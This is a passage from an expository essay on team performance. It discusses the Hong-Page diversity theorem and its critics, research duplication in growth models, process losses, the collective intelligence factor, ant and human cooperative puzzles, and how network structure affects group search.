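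Their evidence came from a computer simulation and a theorem. The simulation places 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gives each a random value. A solver is a list of three different step lengths, such as 4, 7 and 12. From its starting point, it checks the solution four places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with seven places and with twelve. It repeats the list until none of the three steps reaches a higher value. Its score is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

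Solvers in a team take turns, each continuing from where the last got stuck, until none of them can find anything better. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with step lengths from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different solvers. Teams of the nine highest scorers reached an average value of 92.53 out of 100. Teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82 and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

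The best solvers lost because they were too similar. On one of the landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best solvers used step lengths of both 4 and 12, and the team used only five different lengths in total. Nine random solvers would use, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible lengths. When one of the best solvers gets stuck at a point, the others therefore tend to get stuck there too, while a random team usually has some step that leads away from it.

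The result concerns a team's composition rather than its size, but it also implies a limit on how much adding members can help. Once a team has all twelve step lengths, a new member can't help it when it gets stuck, because further progress would take longer steps than anyone in the pool can make.

In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that diverse teams benefit because people's tools can achieve more together than separately. The formula for independent searchers leaves out this benefit because it counts only the best result that any member reached alone. In a relay, the team can reach a solution that no member would have found alone from the same starting point.

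### What the theorem assumes

Page has called the theorem a mathematical truth and presented it as a reason for employers to look for difference instead of simply hiring the highest scorers. Mathematical truth guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets these out in full. In plain words, they are:

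- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, exactly one solution is best, and no two have the same value.
- A solver never replaces a solution with a worse one, and gains nothing from a second try at the point where it stopped.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some solver in the pool will move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
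- A team's members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make progress.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver, and teams may include many copies of the same one.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that with probability one there is some team size N, and some larger pool of solvers, for which N random solvers do better than the N best.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrated this with a die representing a pool of six different solvers. Rolling it 50 times picks the random team, which has a more than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers. Rolling it 10,000 times provides the candidates for the best team. The highest-scoring solver will come up far more than 50 times, so the 50 best candidates are all copies of that solver. Because the copies get stuck in the same places, together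 they can do no more than one of them could alone.

The theorem therefore compares the whole pool, including its best member, with the best member alone. The assumptions guarantee that the whole pool always finds the best solution and that no single solver always does. Thompson concludes that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. She also objects to treating copies of an algorithm as people, since ten people painting a house would probably divide up the walls, while ten copies might paint the same wall ten times.

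She also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page originally stated it, because they did not rule out ties. For example, two mediocre solutions might have equal value, and solvers might either stay where they are or move from one to the other. Some solver would always move on from at least one of the two, or make a move that looks like progress, without ever reaching a better solution.

Page replied that he had meant that some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. The economist Daniel Kuehn argued that a simple tie-breaking rule would repair the theorem. Romaniega answered that the rule would choose between the two mediocre solutions without leading to a better one. Page's version repairs the theorem but makes the conclusion more obvious, because it states outright that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution.

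Romaniega adds that the same assumptions imply that large enough random teams always agree unanimously on the best solution, which few real committees do. He also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, in which a less diverse team of able solvers beats a fully diverse team. One member of the diverse team who makes one solution worse is enough, because the team can then get stuck in a disagreement. This theorem's assumptions also largely contain its conclusion, and Romaniega doesn't claim that we can learn anything about society from it. But it does show that which team wins depends on whether an added member can make a solution worse.

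This matters for arguments that larger groups are better because they are more diverse. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used Hong and Page's theorem to argue that including everyone in a decision is the easiest way to get diversity, and that adding an uninformed member may delay deliberation but won't make its outcome worse. Romaniega replies that the theorem assumes such members do no harm. He is right about that, and the assumption is strong, because it requires every member to recognise every bad proposal and keep the better one already in place.

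Defenders of the original result have a good answer to part of this criticism, because the simulation doesn't depend on the theorem. It uses no copies, and it compares teams of the best individuals with teams of random ones, at a fixed team size. Thompson herself notes that it violates the theorem's assumptions. For example, in a ring of 2,000 places where the longest step is 20, every solver gets stuck at the second-best solution unless the best one lies within the next 20 places, which it does only about 1% of the time. Grim and colleagues consider the simulation the main support for Hong and Page's claim, which they find secure for the landscapes that Hong and Page used.

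Thompson also reproduced the simulation, but attributed the outcome to randomness. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, maximally diverse teams should beat random ones, but hers did worse than the median random team. Grim and colleagues found that maximally diverse teams did better than random ones, probably because they measured diversity differently. Under Hong and Page's measure, which Thompson used, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 are as different as two lists can be, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating step lengths within a team. Their result fits the explanation that random teams win by covering more of the available steps.

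A coach choosing a relay team picks the fastest runners, but the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson argues that Hong and Page's results show it isn't true by definition that every team should consist of the best individuals. I think the theorem can support little more than this modest conclusion. We need the simulations to tell when choosing the best individuals is a mistake.

### Rugged and smooth problems

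The original simulation gives neighbouring solutions unrelated values, so a solver that does well on one landscape may do badly on the next. In an earlier version of their paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between solvers' scores on two fully random landscapes. The highest scorers had mostly been lucky on one landscape and had little capability for this kind of task.

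To model problems where skill at one carries over to another, the researchers made the landscapes smoother. They placed random values some distance apart and filled the gaps with slopes. When the average distance between these values was two places, the correlation between scores on different landscapes rose to 0.96. At about four places, teams of the best solvers began to beat random teams. Their lead was small. At six places, they averaged 0.760 and the random teams averaged 0.756.

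Random teams recovered when solvers could use a wider range of steps. With values eight places apart, the best solvers won when the longest step was 12, but random teams won when it was 24 or more. As a rough rule, random teams did better once the longest step was at least three times the distance between the random values. Diversity is more valuable when there are more methods to try, because a team of similar experts leaves more of those methods untried.

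The best mix of members also depended on how the team worked. Grim and colleagues compared the relay with a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at once and then all continue from the best result. In tournaments, teams that mixed the highest scorers with random solvers beat teams made up of only one type, and teams of nine did best with three or four high scorers. Relay teams of nine on smooth landscapes did best with seven or eight high scorers and one or two random solvers.

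A single best solver usually did far worse than any team of nine, so team size mattered more here than individual ability. But on very smooth landscapes with steps of up to 24, one expert beat nine random solvers working as a relay. Which matters more can therefore depend on the shape of the problem, even when the solvers follow the same rules.

*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) uses simulations and experiments with people to compare chains, in which each person continues from the previous person's solution, with groups whose members work alone before the best solution is selected. Which method worked better depended on how complex the problem was and how much freedom each person had to change a solution, which the researchers treat as part of skill.

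It is also unclear how often real problems resemble the landscapes where random teams do better. According to the literature summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more than individual ability when people estimate quantities, but less in difficult technical or mathematical problems. This is some reason to check that the best candidates for an engineering team get stuck in the same places before applying Hong and Page's result to it.

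### Duplicated effort in research

Researchers who don't know what others are doing can waste effort by trying the same thing. Suppose there are 100 promising approaches to a problem and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will try 9.6 different approaches on average, a hundred will try 63, and two hundred will try 87. Doubling the number of researchers from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the number of approaches tried, but doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 37%.

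Economists represent this waste by an exponent on the number of researchers. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the production of new ideas is

new ideas per year = δ × N^λ × A^φ,

where N is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is the one that describes duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. If it is 0.75, doubling them adds 68%, and if it is 0.5, only 41%. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

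Nobody knows λ precisely. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses λ = 1 as its main case and 0.75 as a check on the results. They wrote that there was no consensus on the right value, treated 0.5 as an extreme adjustment, and mentioned that λ could exceed 1 if researchers help each other enough. These values are assumptions for testing a result, so the range from 0.5 to 1 isn't a margin of error around a measurement.

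Their main finding holds for any value in that range. They estimated that the effective number of researchers in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity of research had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall occurred because the number of researchers grew while economic growth did not speed up. If λ were 0.75, the 23-fold rise would amount to only a 10.5-fold rise in research effort after allowing for duplication, and productivity would have fallen by a factor of about 19. If λ were 0.5, the factor would be between 8 and 9. So duplication could explain much of the apparent decline, but hardly all of it.

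Growth figures alone can't distinguish duplication from harder problems, because the two have similar effects. In Jones's model, when researchers and ideas both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of ideas equals λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of researchers. If researchers increase by 4% a year and ideas by 1%, the ratio must be one quarter, which fits both λ = 1 with φ = −3 and λ = 0.5 with φ = −1. In the first case, researchers duplicate no work, and the difficulty of finding ideas rises very quickly. In the second, they duplicate a lot of work, and the difficulty rises more slowly.

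Treating λ as constant is a simplification. In the example with 100 approaches, λ is about 0.93 when the number of researchers grows from 10 to 20, about 0.45 from 100 to 200, and only 0.18 from 200 to 400. An exponent estimated from a small field may therefore be far too high for a field that is about to become ten times larger. The researchers could avoid most of the waste by telling each other what they are working on, though this takes time.

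The model can represent better researchers in more than one way. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by the wage of skilled workers, so someone paid twice that wage in effect counts as two researchers. This makes sense if the better researcher does the same kind of work twice as fast. In the example, a hundred people who can each try two approaches cover about 87 approaches, the same as two hundred people who try one each, so doubling speed causes as much duplication as doubling the number of researchers.

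But a better researcher may also find things that the others would never find. Four hundred researchers will have tried 98 of the 100 approaches, and adding another four hundred brings the total to almost exactly 100. If better training opened up a second hundred approaches, the original four hundred would try 173. If greater ability doubled the value of every idea, matching that gain by adding researchers would take 2^(1/λ) times as many, which is about 2.5 times as many when λ is 0.75 and four times as many when it is 0.5. The more researchers duplicate each other's work, the more of them it takes to match this kind of ability.

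## Working as a team: member ability, collaboration and coordination costs

Every team faces the same trade-off as researchers who spend time keeping each other informed to avoid duplicating work. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a team's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its *process losses*. Its potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly. Some process losses are *coordination costs*, which are the time, attention or accuracy that members lose in communicating and fitting their work together. Others arise because people try less hard in a group.

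### Whose ability counts

A team's potential depends on how the task combines its members' work. Steiner called a task *additive* if the result is the sum of everyone's efforts, as when neighbours shovel snow off a street. A task is *disjunctive* if the best member determines the result, as in a search where one right answer is enough. It is *conjunctive* if the weakest member determines the result, as when climbers on one rope can go no faster than the slowest. He called a task *compensatory* if the team averages its members' judgments, because one member's error can offset another's.

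Suppose three people can do 10, 8 and 5 units of work an hour.

| | Additive task | Disjunctive task | Conjunctive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| The ablest improves by 2 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| The weakest improves by 2 | 25 | 10 | 7 |
| A fourth person joins, who can do 4 | 27 | 10 | 4 |

Adding the same newcomer raises the team's performance on the additive task more than either improvement does, has no effect on the disjunctive task, and lowers performance on the conjunctive task.

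Conjunctive tasks, in which every member must succeed, get harder as a group grows. If ten people must each complete a step and each succeeds 95% of the time, the group succeeds 60% of the time. With twenty people it succeeds only 36% of the time, while raising the original ten to 99% would take it to 90%. Similarly, if ability follows a normal distribution, the weakest of a hundred random people is on average almost one standard deviation below the weakest of ten. A group that grew from ten to a hundred would have to raise everyone's ability by that much to keep its weakest member at the same level.

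Extra people can still help if they share the weakest member's job. If the three people in the table run successive stations on an assembly line, the line produces 5 units an hour. A newcomer who can do only 4 units an hour raises the slowest station's capacity to 9, and the line then produces 8, the limit of the next slowest station.

The member who limits a group's performance need not be the least able. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes a game in which each player picks a number without consulting the others. Each player's payoff depends on their own number and the lowest number anyone picks. Players who pick 5 win the most points if everyone else does too, but lose points if somebody picks 1. One player who doesn't trust the others can therefore hold back a group of very able people.

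*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) in which Bell found that Steiner's task types made little or no difference to how well members' intelligence predicted a group's performance. We would expect the type of task to matter, but most of the groups were small, which may partly explain the result. In groups of three random people, the correlation between the members' average ability and the best member's ability is 0.77 if ability is normally distributed, and it is the same for the weakest member. When the three measures are this closely related, it is hard to tell whose ability matters. Real tasks also mix the types. For example, a team writing a report needs one good idea, a lot of work and no serious mistakes.

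### The cost of keeping in touch

A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Each person can pair with N − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Doubling the size of a large group therefore roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

Suppose each link takes up a fraction c of both people's working time, and everyone keeps in touch with everyone else. Each person then has 1 − c(N − 1) of their time left, and the group's output on an additive task is

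N × a × [1 − c(N − 1)],

where a is what one person produces alone. The table uses c = 2%, which is only an illustration.

| Members | Possible links | Time left for work | Output, as a multiple of one person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 22% | 8.8 |
| 51 | 1,275 | 0% | 0 |

A group of this kind can produce at most 13 times as much as one person. Hiring can raise the output of a ten-member group by at most 59%, so training that makes every member 60% more productive would raise output more than hiring any number of people.

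Large organisations avoid this by limiting how many people each member talks to. If each member has only k ties, everyone keeps a fraction 1 − ck of their time for work however large the group becomes, so output again grows in proportion to N. But news then has to pass through several people before it reaches everyone.

### Lost effort and lost coordination

The best-known measurements of process loss come from the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann. In work published in 1913, he compared how hard men pulled alone and together. Each man contributed less force as the group grew, and men in a group of eight contributed, on average, only about half as much as a man pulling alone. This decline is called the *Ringelmann effect*, and a proposed scaling law for teams of AI agents is also named after him. The men may have pulled at slightly different moments, or they may have pulled less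 hard, and we can't tell which from the total force.

Later researchers separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination by making people believe they were in a group when they were working alone. In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues had blindfolded volunteers pull on a rope, thinking that others were pulling behind them. Nobody else was pulling, so coordination couldn't fail, but the volunteers still pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone.

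In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins measured how much groups lose to poor coordination and to reduced individual effort by asking people to shout as loudly as they could.

| | Noise per person in a real group | Noise per person in an imagined group | What remains after coordination losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 66% | 82% | 80% |
| Six people | 36% | 74% | 49% |

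The percentages in the first two columns are relative to shouting alone, and the last column is the first column divided by the second. In groups of six, people put in about a quarter less effort, and poor coordination then halved what was left. Some of the coordination loss came from sound waves partly cancelling each other, so we can't assume the same proportions for a committee.

Reduced effort and poor coordination call for different remedies. Giving people credit for their own contribution may make them try harder, but it won't make them pull at the same moment. Neither loss is necessarily smaller for abler people. If the percentage lost at each group size stays the same, doubling everyone's lung power doubles the noise, while going from two shouters to six raises it by only 64%.

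### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in 192 groups to see whether groups show the same pattern.

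In one study, 40 groups of three did five tests, which involved visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas, negotiation and setting priorities. In the other, 152 groups of two to five people did ten tests. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a single hidden quantity that could account for the correlations between the tests. The first factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variance in one study and 44% in the other. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) compares these figures with the 30% to 50% that the first factor typically explains in tests of individuals.

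The factor had little to do with how intelligent the members were. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the correlation as 0.52 when groups played checkers against a computer and 0.28 when they designed buildings. Average IQ had a correlation of 0.18 with performance on both tasks, so the factor was a much better predictor in the smaller study, which used checkers, but only somewhat better in the larger one.

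Three other things correlated with a high score. The first was *social perceptiveness*, measured with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a 36-item test in which people see only the eyes in a photograph and choose what the person is thinking or feeling. The second was equal participation, measured by how much the number of speaking turns varied between members. The third was the proportion of women in the group, mainly because women scored higher on the eyes test.

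It isn't clear what the eyes test measures. Engel and colleagues found that it predicted collective intelligence equally well when groups communicated only by text and couldn't see one another's eyes. The test may therefore reflect a broader ability to work out what others are thinking, or something else that helps with tests. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* adds that many people without autism or similar conditions score near the maximum, which makes the test a poor measure of differences between them.

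The 43% also sounds more impressive than it is. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first factor by this method accounts for

[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

of the total variance. Five tests that have nothing in common would still give 20%, and an average correlation of 0.27 gives 42%. With ten tests, the same correlation gives 34%. So a factor that "explains 43%" can come from tests that are only loosely related. Barlow and Dennis, who gave groups only three tests, found a first factor of 42% although half the correlations between their tasks weren't positive.

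In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues calculated that the collective intelligence factor, *c*, accounts for 30% of the variance in a typical group test. Some statisticians recommend at least 50%. But the general intelligence factor, *g*, also accounted for 30% of the variance in the individual intelligence test that Rowe had used in his own research, so a critic who rejected *c* for this reason might have to reject *g* as well.

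### Does collaboration matter more than skill?

Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, combined data from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They again found a general factor, with an average correlation of 0.27 between tasks, and used machine learning to rank its predictors. Collaboration process was about twice as important as individual skill. Social perceptiveness, the proportion of women, age range and group size also helped predict the factor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021).

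To measure individual skill, the researchers looked at how well members did the tasks on their own. They measured process from records of what members did while they worked together. Woolley describes three parts:

- *Effort* is the total amount of work that members put into the task.
- *Strategy* covers decisions such as what to do first, and which parts to divide up and which to do together.
- *Skill use* is how closely each member's share of the work matches their relative ability.

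The process measures are close to performance itself, which gives process an advantage in the ranking. In one test, groups copy a text into a shared document as quickly as they can, so the amount of work a group does is almost the same thing as its score. Members' solo skill is measured separately, while the process measures come from the same session as the score. Groups may also work harder because they are doing well.

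A Carnegie Mellon dissertation, *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, proposes combining three such measures into a single indicator that would show in real time how well a group is functioning. The measures could be very useful for this even if the things they measure don't affect how well the group functions.

Experiments provide better evidence that process is a cause. Woolley describes one in which Glikson and colleagues showed members how much effort each was making. The groups became more collectively intelligent, especially those with less conscientious members. In another experiment, software that asked teams questions about their work led them to make more use of each member's strengths. So effort is probably a cause, and other parts of process may be too. But neither experiment shows that process matters twice as much as skill, because testing that would require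 varying skill as well.

Other evidence shows a much smaller difference between member ability and teamwork as predictors of team performance. Rowe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 138 studies in which LePine and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the overall quality of teamwork and team performance. Three earlier meta-analyses of members' average IQ and group performance give a combined correlation of 0.28. The teamwork correlation may be too high, because some of the studies used members' own ratings of performance, and members of a successful team are likely to think well of its teamwork.

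A ranking of predictors, like variance explained, depends on how much each predictor varied among the groups. Studies of small groups of volunteers provide little evidence about what happens when a team grows from five people to fifty.

### The case against a separate factor

Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined six samples from four studies and concluded that a general factor doesn't explain much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. They pointed to low and sometimes negative correlations between tasks, and argued that researchers' freedom to choose among analyses could distort the results. In simulations, they showed that separating out the variation due to individual members can remove most of what the group scores have in common, leaving mainly variation specific to each task. On this view, a team good at writing reports may be no better than others at planning a shopping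 trip.

Rowe and colleagues take this criticism seriously but think it relies too much on the odd correlations, since well-established tests of individual intelligence contain some of these too. Across 12 samples, they found that 163 of 171 correlations between group tests were positive, although most of those were below 0.3.

Bates and Gupta (2017) made almost the opposite criticism. They accepted that groups differ in general ability but argued that these differences just reflect their members' intelligence. In three studies with 106 groups in Britain and India, the tests did share a large common factor. When they combined two of these studies, average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores, and they couldn't distinguish the underlying relationship between the two from a perfect one.

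Woolley replies that studies that found a larger role for individual ability tended to include too many tasks that depend on individual skill. This is plausible, since Bates and Gupta used word puzzles and reasoning tests, on which one member who knows the answer can often supply it for everyone. The copying test in Woolley's own battery, by contrast, rewards coordination because it penalises members who type over each other. But adding coordination tasks also makes group process look more important, and nobody has established which mixture of tasks best represents the work that groups do.

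Groups can score well on some of these tests without working together. Kosinski and colleagues had people take a standard reasoning test alone, then took the most common answer to each question within randomly chosen groups. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, and the combined answers of groups of 12 earned 145. Real groups that score well on such tests may be doing little more than pooling what their members know.

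The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues covers 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the collective intelligence factor in all their attempts, while the attempts in all seven independent samples failed partly or completely. This pattern is a good reason for caution, but the failures are weak evidence on their own. Four of the independent samples had 40 groups or fewer, and a study needs about 84 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The failures also include the work of Bates and Gupta, who found a general factor but thought it was *g*.

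Rowe and colleagues then compared how well the two measures predicted performance on a separate task. The factor's average correlation with performance was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), across eight samples and 857 groups. For members' average IQ, the average correlation was 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.20), across five samples and 366 groups. The IQ correlation is far below the 0.28 in the earlier meta-analyses.

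Several things weaken the comparison that favours Woolley. Her team carried out all but one of the studies behind the 0.26 figure, and the results varied widely. The factor is based on observing a group work together, so it reflects anything that carries over to the next task, including the effect of a member who contributes nothing. Average IQ, however, counts that member as much as everyone else. Some participants may also have scored near the top of the IQ test, which would hide differences between them. Rowe and colleagues recommend remaining sceptical about the factor and continuing to measure members' intelligence.

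Even the correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance understates what a general rise in intelligence might do, because average IQ varies less between groups than IQ does between individuals. In randomly assembled groups of four, the standard deviation of average IQ is 7.5 points, half that of individuals. A correlation of 0.28 therefore means that groups with an average IQ 7.5 points higher tend to perform 0.28 standard deviations better. If the relationship is causal and remains linear, raising every member's IQ by 15 points would improve performance by 0.56 standard deviations. It may not remain linear, since Bell found that average IQ predicted performance better among groups with lower averages.

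Newer studies have not settled whether collective intelligence is a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The two resembled a standard distinction between acquired knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Individual and collective measures both predicted students' marks on group assignments, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47. But 29 groups are too few to establish how many factors there are. They also appear to be the same groups from Rowe's doctoral research that the 2021 review had included. If so, this study isn't another independent test.

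Rowe and colleagues also cite Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only on well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, and several factors on tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflict.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed data from 22 studies with 1,356 groups, the same totals as in 2021. They found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted better than the alternatives they tried, especially for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

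This claim is more detailed than the original one, and it fits the idea that some abilities belong to a team rather than to its members. However, it comes from two of the original researchers, who apparently analyzed the same data. The model also places a general factor above only three others. Three factors have only three correlations between them, and the general factor has three adjustable links, so it can usually match those correlations exactly. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the general factor is real.

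### When a team beats its best member

Most of these studies compare groups with other groups, which doesn't show whether the members would have done better alone. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues tested this with 1,200 people in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021). Everyone first worked alone on problems of varying complexity. The researchers then randomly assigned them to solve similar problems in groups or alone.

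The problems involved assigning students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and there are rules about who can live near whom. *Better together?*, which used a similar task, asked people to place nine students in six rooms under eight such rules. This kind of task is useful because researchers can make it more complex by adding students, rooms and rules while leaving everything else the same. One person can see at a glance how to solve an easy version, but in a hard one, moving a student to a better room may break a rule and force several others to move.

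Almaatouq and colleagues found that on complex problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, with efficiency defined as the quality of the solution relative to the time it took. Groups had no such advantage on simple problems. The study also measured gains from working together separately from process losses, and found that the balance between them changed with complexity. This is likely because discussion takes time on every problem but is only worth that time when there is too much for one person to keep track of.

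Random assignment makes this good evidence that the same kind of people can gain or lose by working together, depending on the task. The gain was mainly in speed, however. Groups found better solutions than most individuals, but not better than the highest-scoring ones. Speed here means elapsed time, so a group of three that finishes as fast as its fastest member would alone uses three times as much labour. An employer who pays by the hour might still prefer to let people work alone.

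### Ants, people and the same puzzle

Very few problems suit an individual, a small group and a crowd alike. In discussing how to study collective cognition, *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* suggests moving loads as an exception, since ants carry small items alone and large ones together. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues used this task to compare ants with people in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*.

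Ants and people both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers with narrow openings between them. The load fits through only if it turns the right way at the right moment, and the obvious move leads to a dead end. Ants tried the puzzle alone and in groups of about seven and about 80. People tried it alone and in groups of six to nine and 26, with a larger maze for larger groups. They pulled on handles fitted with force meters, much as ants grip a load with their jaws. In some trials, the researchers told people not to speak or gesture and had them wear masks and sunglasses.

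Larger groups of ants were better at moving a load through a maze. No single ant understands the maze's shape, but ants moving the same load tend to align their pulling, so a large group keeps moving in one direction for longer. This persistence works like a short-term memory. When the load hits a wall, a large group is more likely to slide along it and find the opening instead of going back and repeating the same mistake.

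People didn't improve in larger groups. When they could talk, a group did about as well as its average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. When they couldn't, groups did worse than people working alone. They tended to choose the most obvious move because others were most likely to choose it too. The Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* describes these as short-term solutions that hurt the group later.

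This puzzle puts groups of people at a particular disadvantage. Everyone is holding the same object and has to move with it, so the best member can't simply solve the puzzle and announce the answer. A person who knows what to do must first persuade the others, and that gets harder as the group grows. Ants lose less by joining a group because none of them has a plan to give up. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human groups generally fail to improve with size. On the room problems, people could discuss possible solutions and try them without having to move together.

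It also doesn't show that large numbers can replace ability. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, said in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does. Adding more ants doesn't always help either. Ants that have just grabbed a load know where the nest is and briefly steer the others. Simulations in *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) indicate that groups of a certain size respond best to such an ant. In smaller groups the carriers pull too independently to follow the newcomer, while in much larger ones a single newcomer has too little influence to turn the load.

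## How the pattern of connections changes the result

Ants carrying the same load feel each other's pulls through it, so they share information whether the team has seven members or 80. People usually have more choice about whom they share information with. If 16 people all talk to one another, they need 120 links, and news reaches everyone in one step. If they each talk only to their two neighbors in a circle, they need 16 links, and news takes up to eight steps to reach everyone.

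Researchers call a network *efficient* when information reaches everyone in few steps. Efficient networks take more time to maintain, as in the earlier example where a fully linked team had no time left for work. But even when communication takes no time, sharing everything at once can give a worse result.

### Why fast copying can end a search too early

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents working on the same problem. Each solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible solutions. The value of each choice depends on several of the others, which makes the problem *rugged*, meaning that it has many *local peaks*. A local peak is a solution that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist.

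Agents start with random solutions and repeat the same steps:

1. An agent looks at the solutions of the agents it has ties to.
2. If any of these is better than its own, it copies the best one.
3. Otherwise it changes one of its own 20 choices at random, and keeps the change if the solution improves.

When all the agents can see each other's solutions, nearly all of them copy the best starting solution in the first round. The group does well early on because even its worst member now has a good solution. But all 100 agents then climb towards the same peak. If each tries one random change to the same solution, they test 19.9 of the 20 possible changes on average, so another hundred agents would add almost nothing. The group therefore searches like one very thorough individual and stops improving at the same point.

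When the agents form a line, a good solution spreads only one place in each direction per round. It needs up to 99 rounds to reach everyone, and meanwhile agents elsewhere climb other peaks. Some of these peaks are higher, and the solutions found there then spread too. Lazer and Friedman found that networks that spread solutions quickly did better in the short run, while slower ones did better in the long run. With an intermediate amount of time, moderately connected groups did best.

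Splitting a large group into separate smaller ones can improve its chance of finding the best solution. As a simplified example, suppose that any group whose members copy each other ends up on a single peak, which is the highest one 10% of the time. A fully connected group of 100 then finds the highest peak 10% of the time, while ten separate groups of ten find it 65% of the time if they compare results at the end. This ignores the slower progress of small groups, but it shows why adding people to a group that has already converged doesn't add independent searches.

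*Copy or collaborate?* (2025), another modelling study, found that groups whose members use their connections only to copy better performers often do worse than the same people working independently.

### What happens when people do the searching

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea with people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 played a game about drilling for oil. Players chose where to drill on a map and saw where some of the others had drilled and how much they had earned. Efficient networks did better than inefficient ones, even though the map had one main peak and many smaller ones, which should have favoured inefficient networks.

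Several differences from Lazer and Friedman's simulation could explain this. Every player saw the results of exactly three others, so even the most efficient network was far from complete. The game lasted 15 rounds, and efficient networks also led early in the simulation. Players could drill anywhere on the map, so a player on a minor peak could leave it in one move, while a simulated agent could change only one choice at a time.

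Mason and Watts found that the network, strategic considerations and the difference in payoff between peaks influenced whether players explored or used a known solution, so copying wasn't automatic. Someone who sees a neighbour doing well may keep looking and copy them later. If enough people do this, news of a good solution can spread without ending the search.

The result changed when Brackbill and Centola removed some of this freedom. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), they ran competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models and adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with inefficient networks won every trial. They did better on both the best solution anyone found and the average quality of members' solutions, although efficient networks might have had the advantage on the average because they spread good solutions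 faster.

This result is strong evidence that Lazer and Friedman's mechanism can work in people who search much like the simulated agents. It doesn't contradict the oil game, where people searched differently. But the two experiments also used different problems, so we can't be sure the copying rule explains the whole difference in results.

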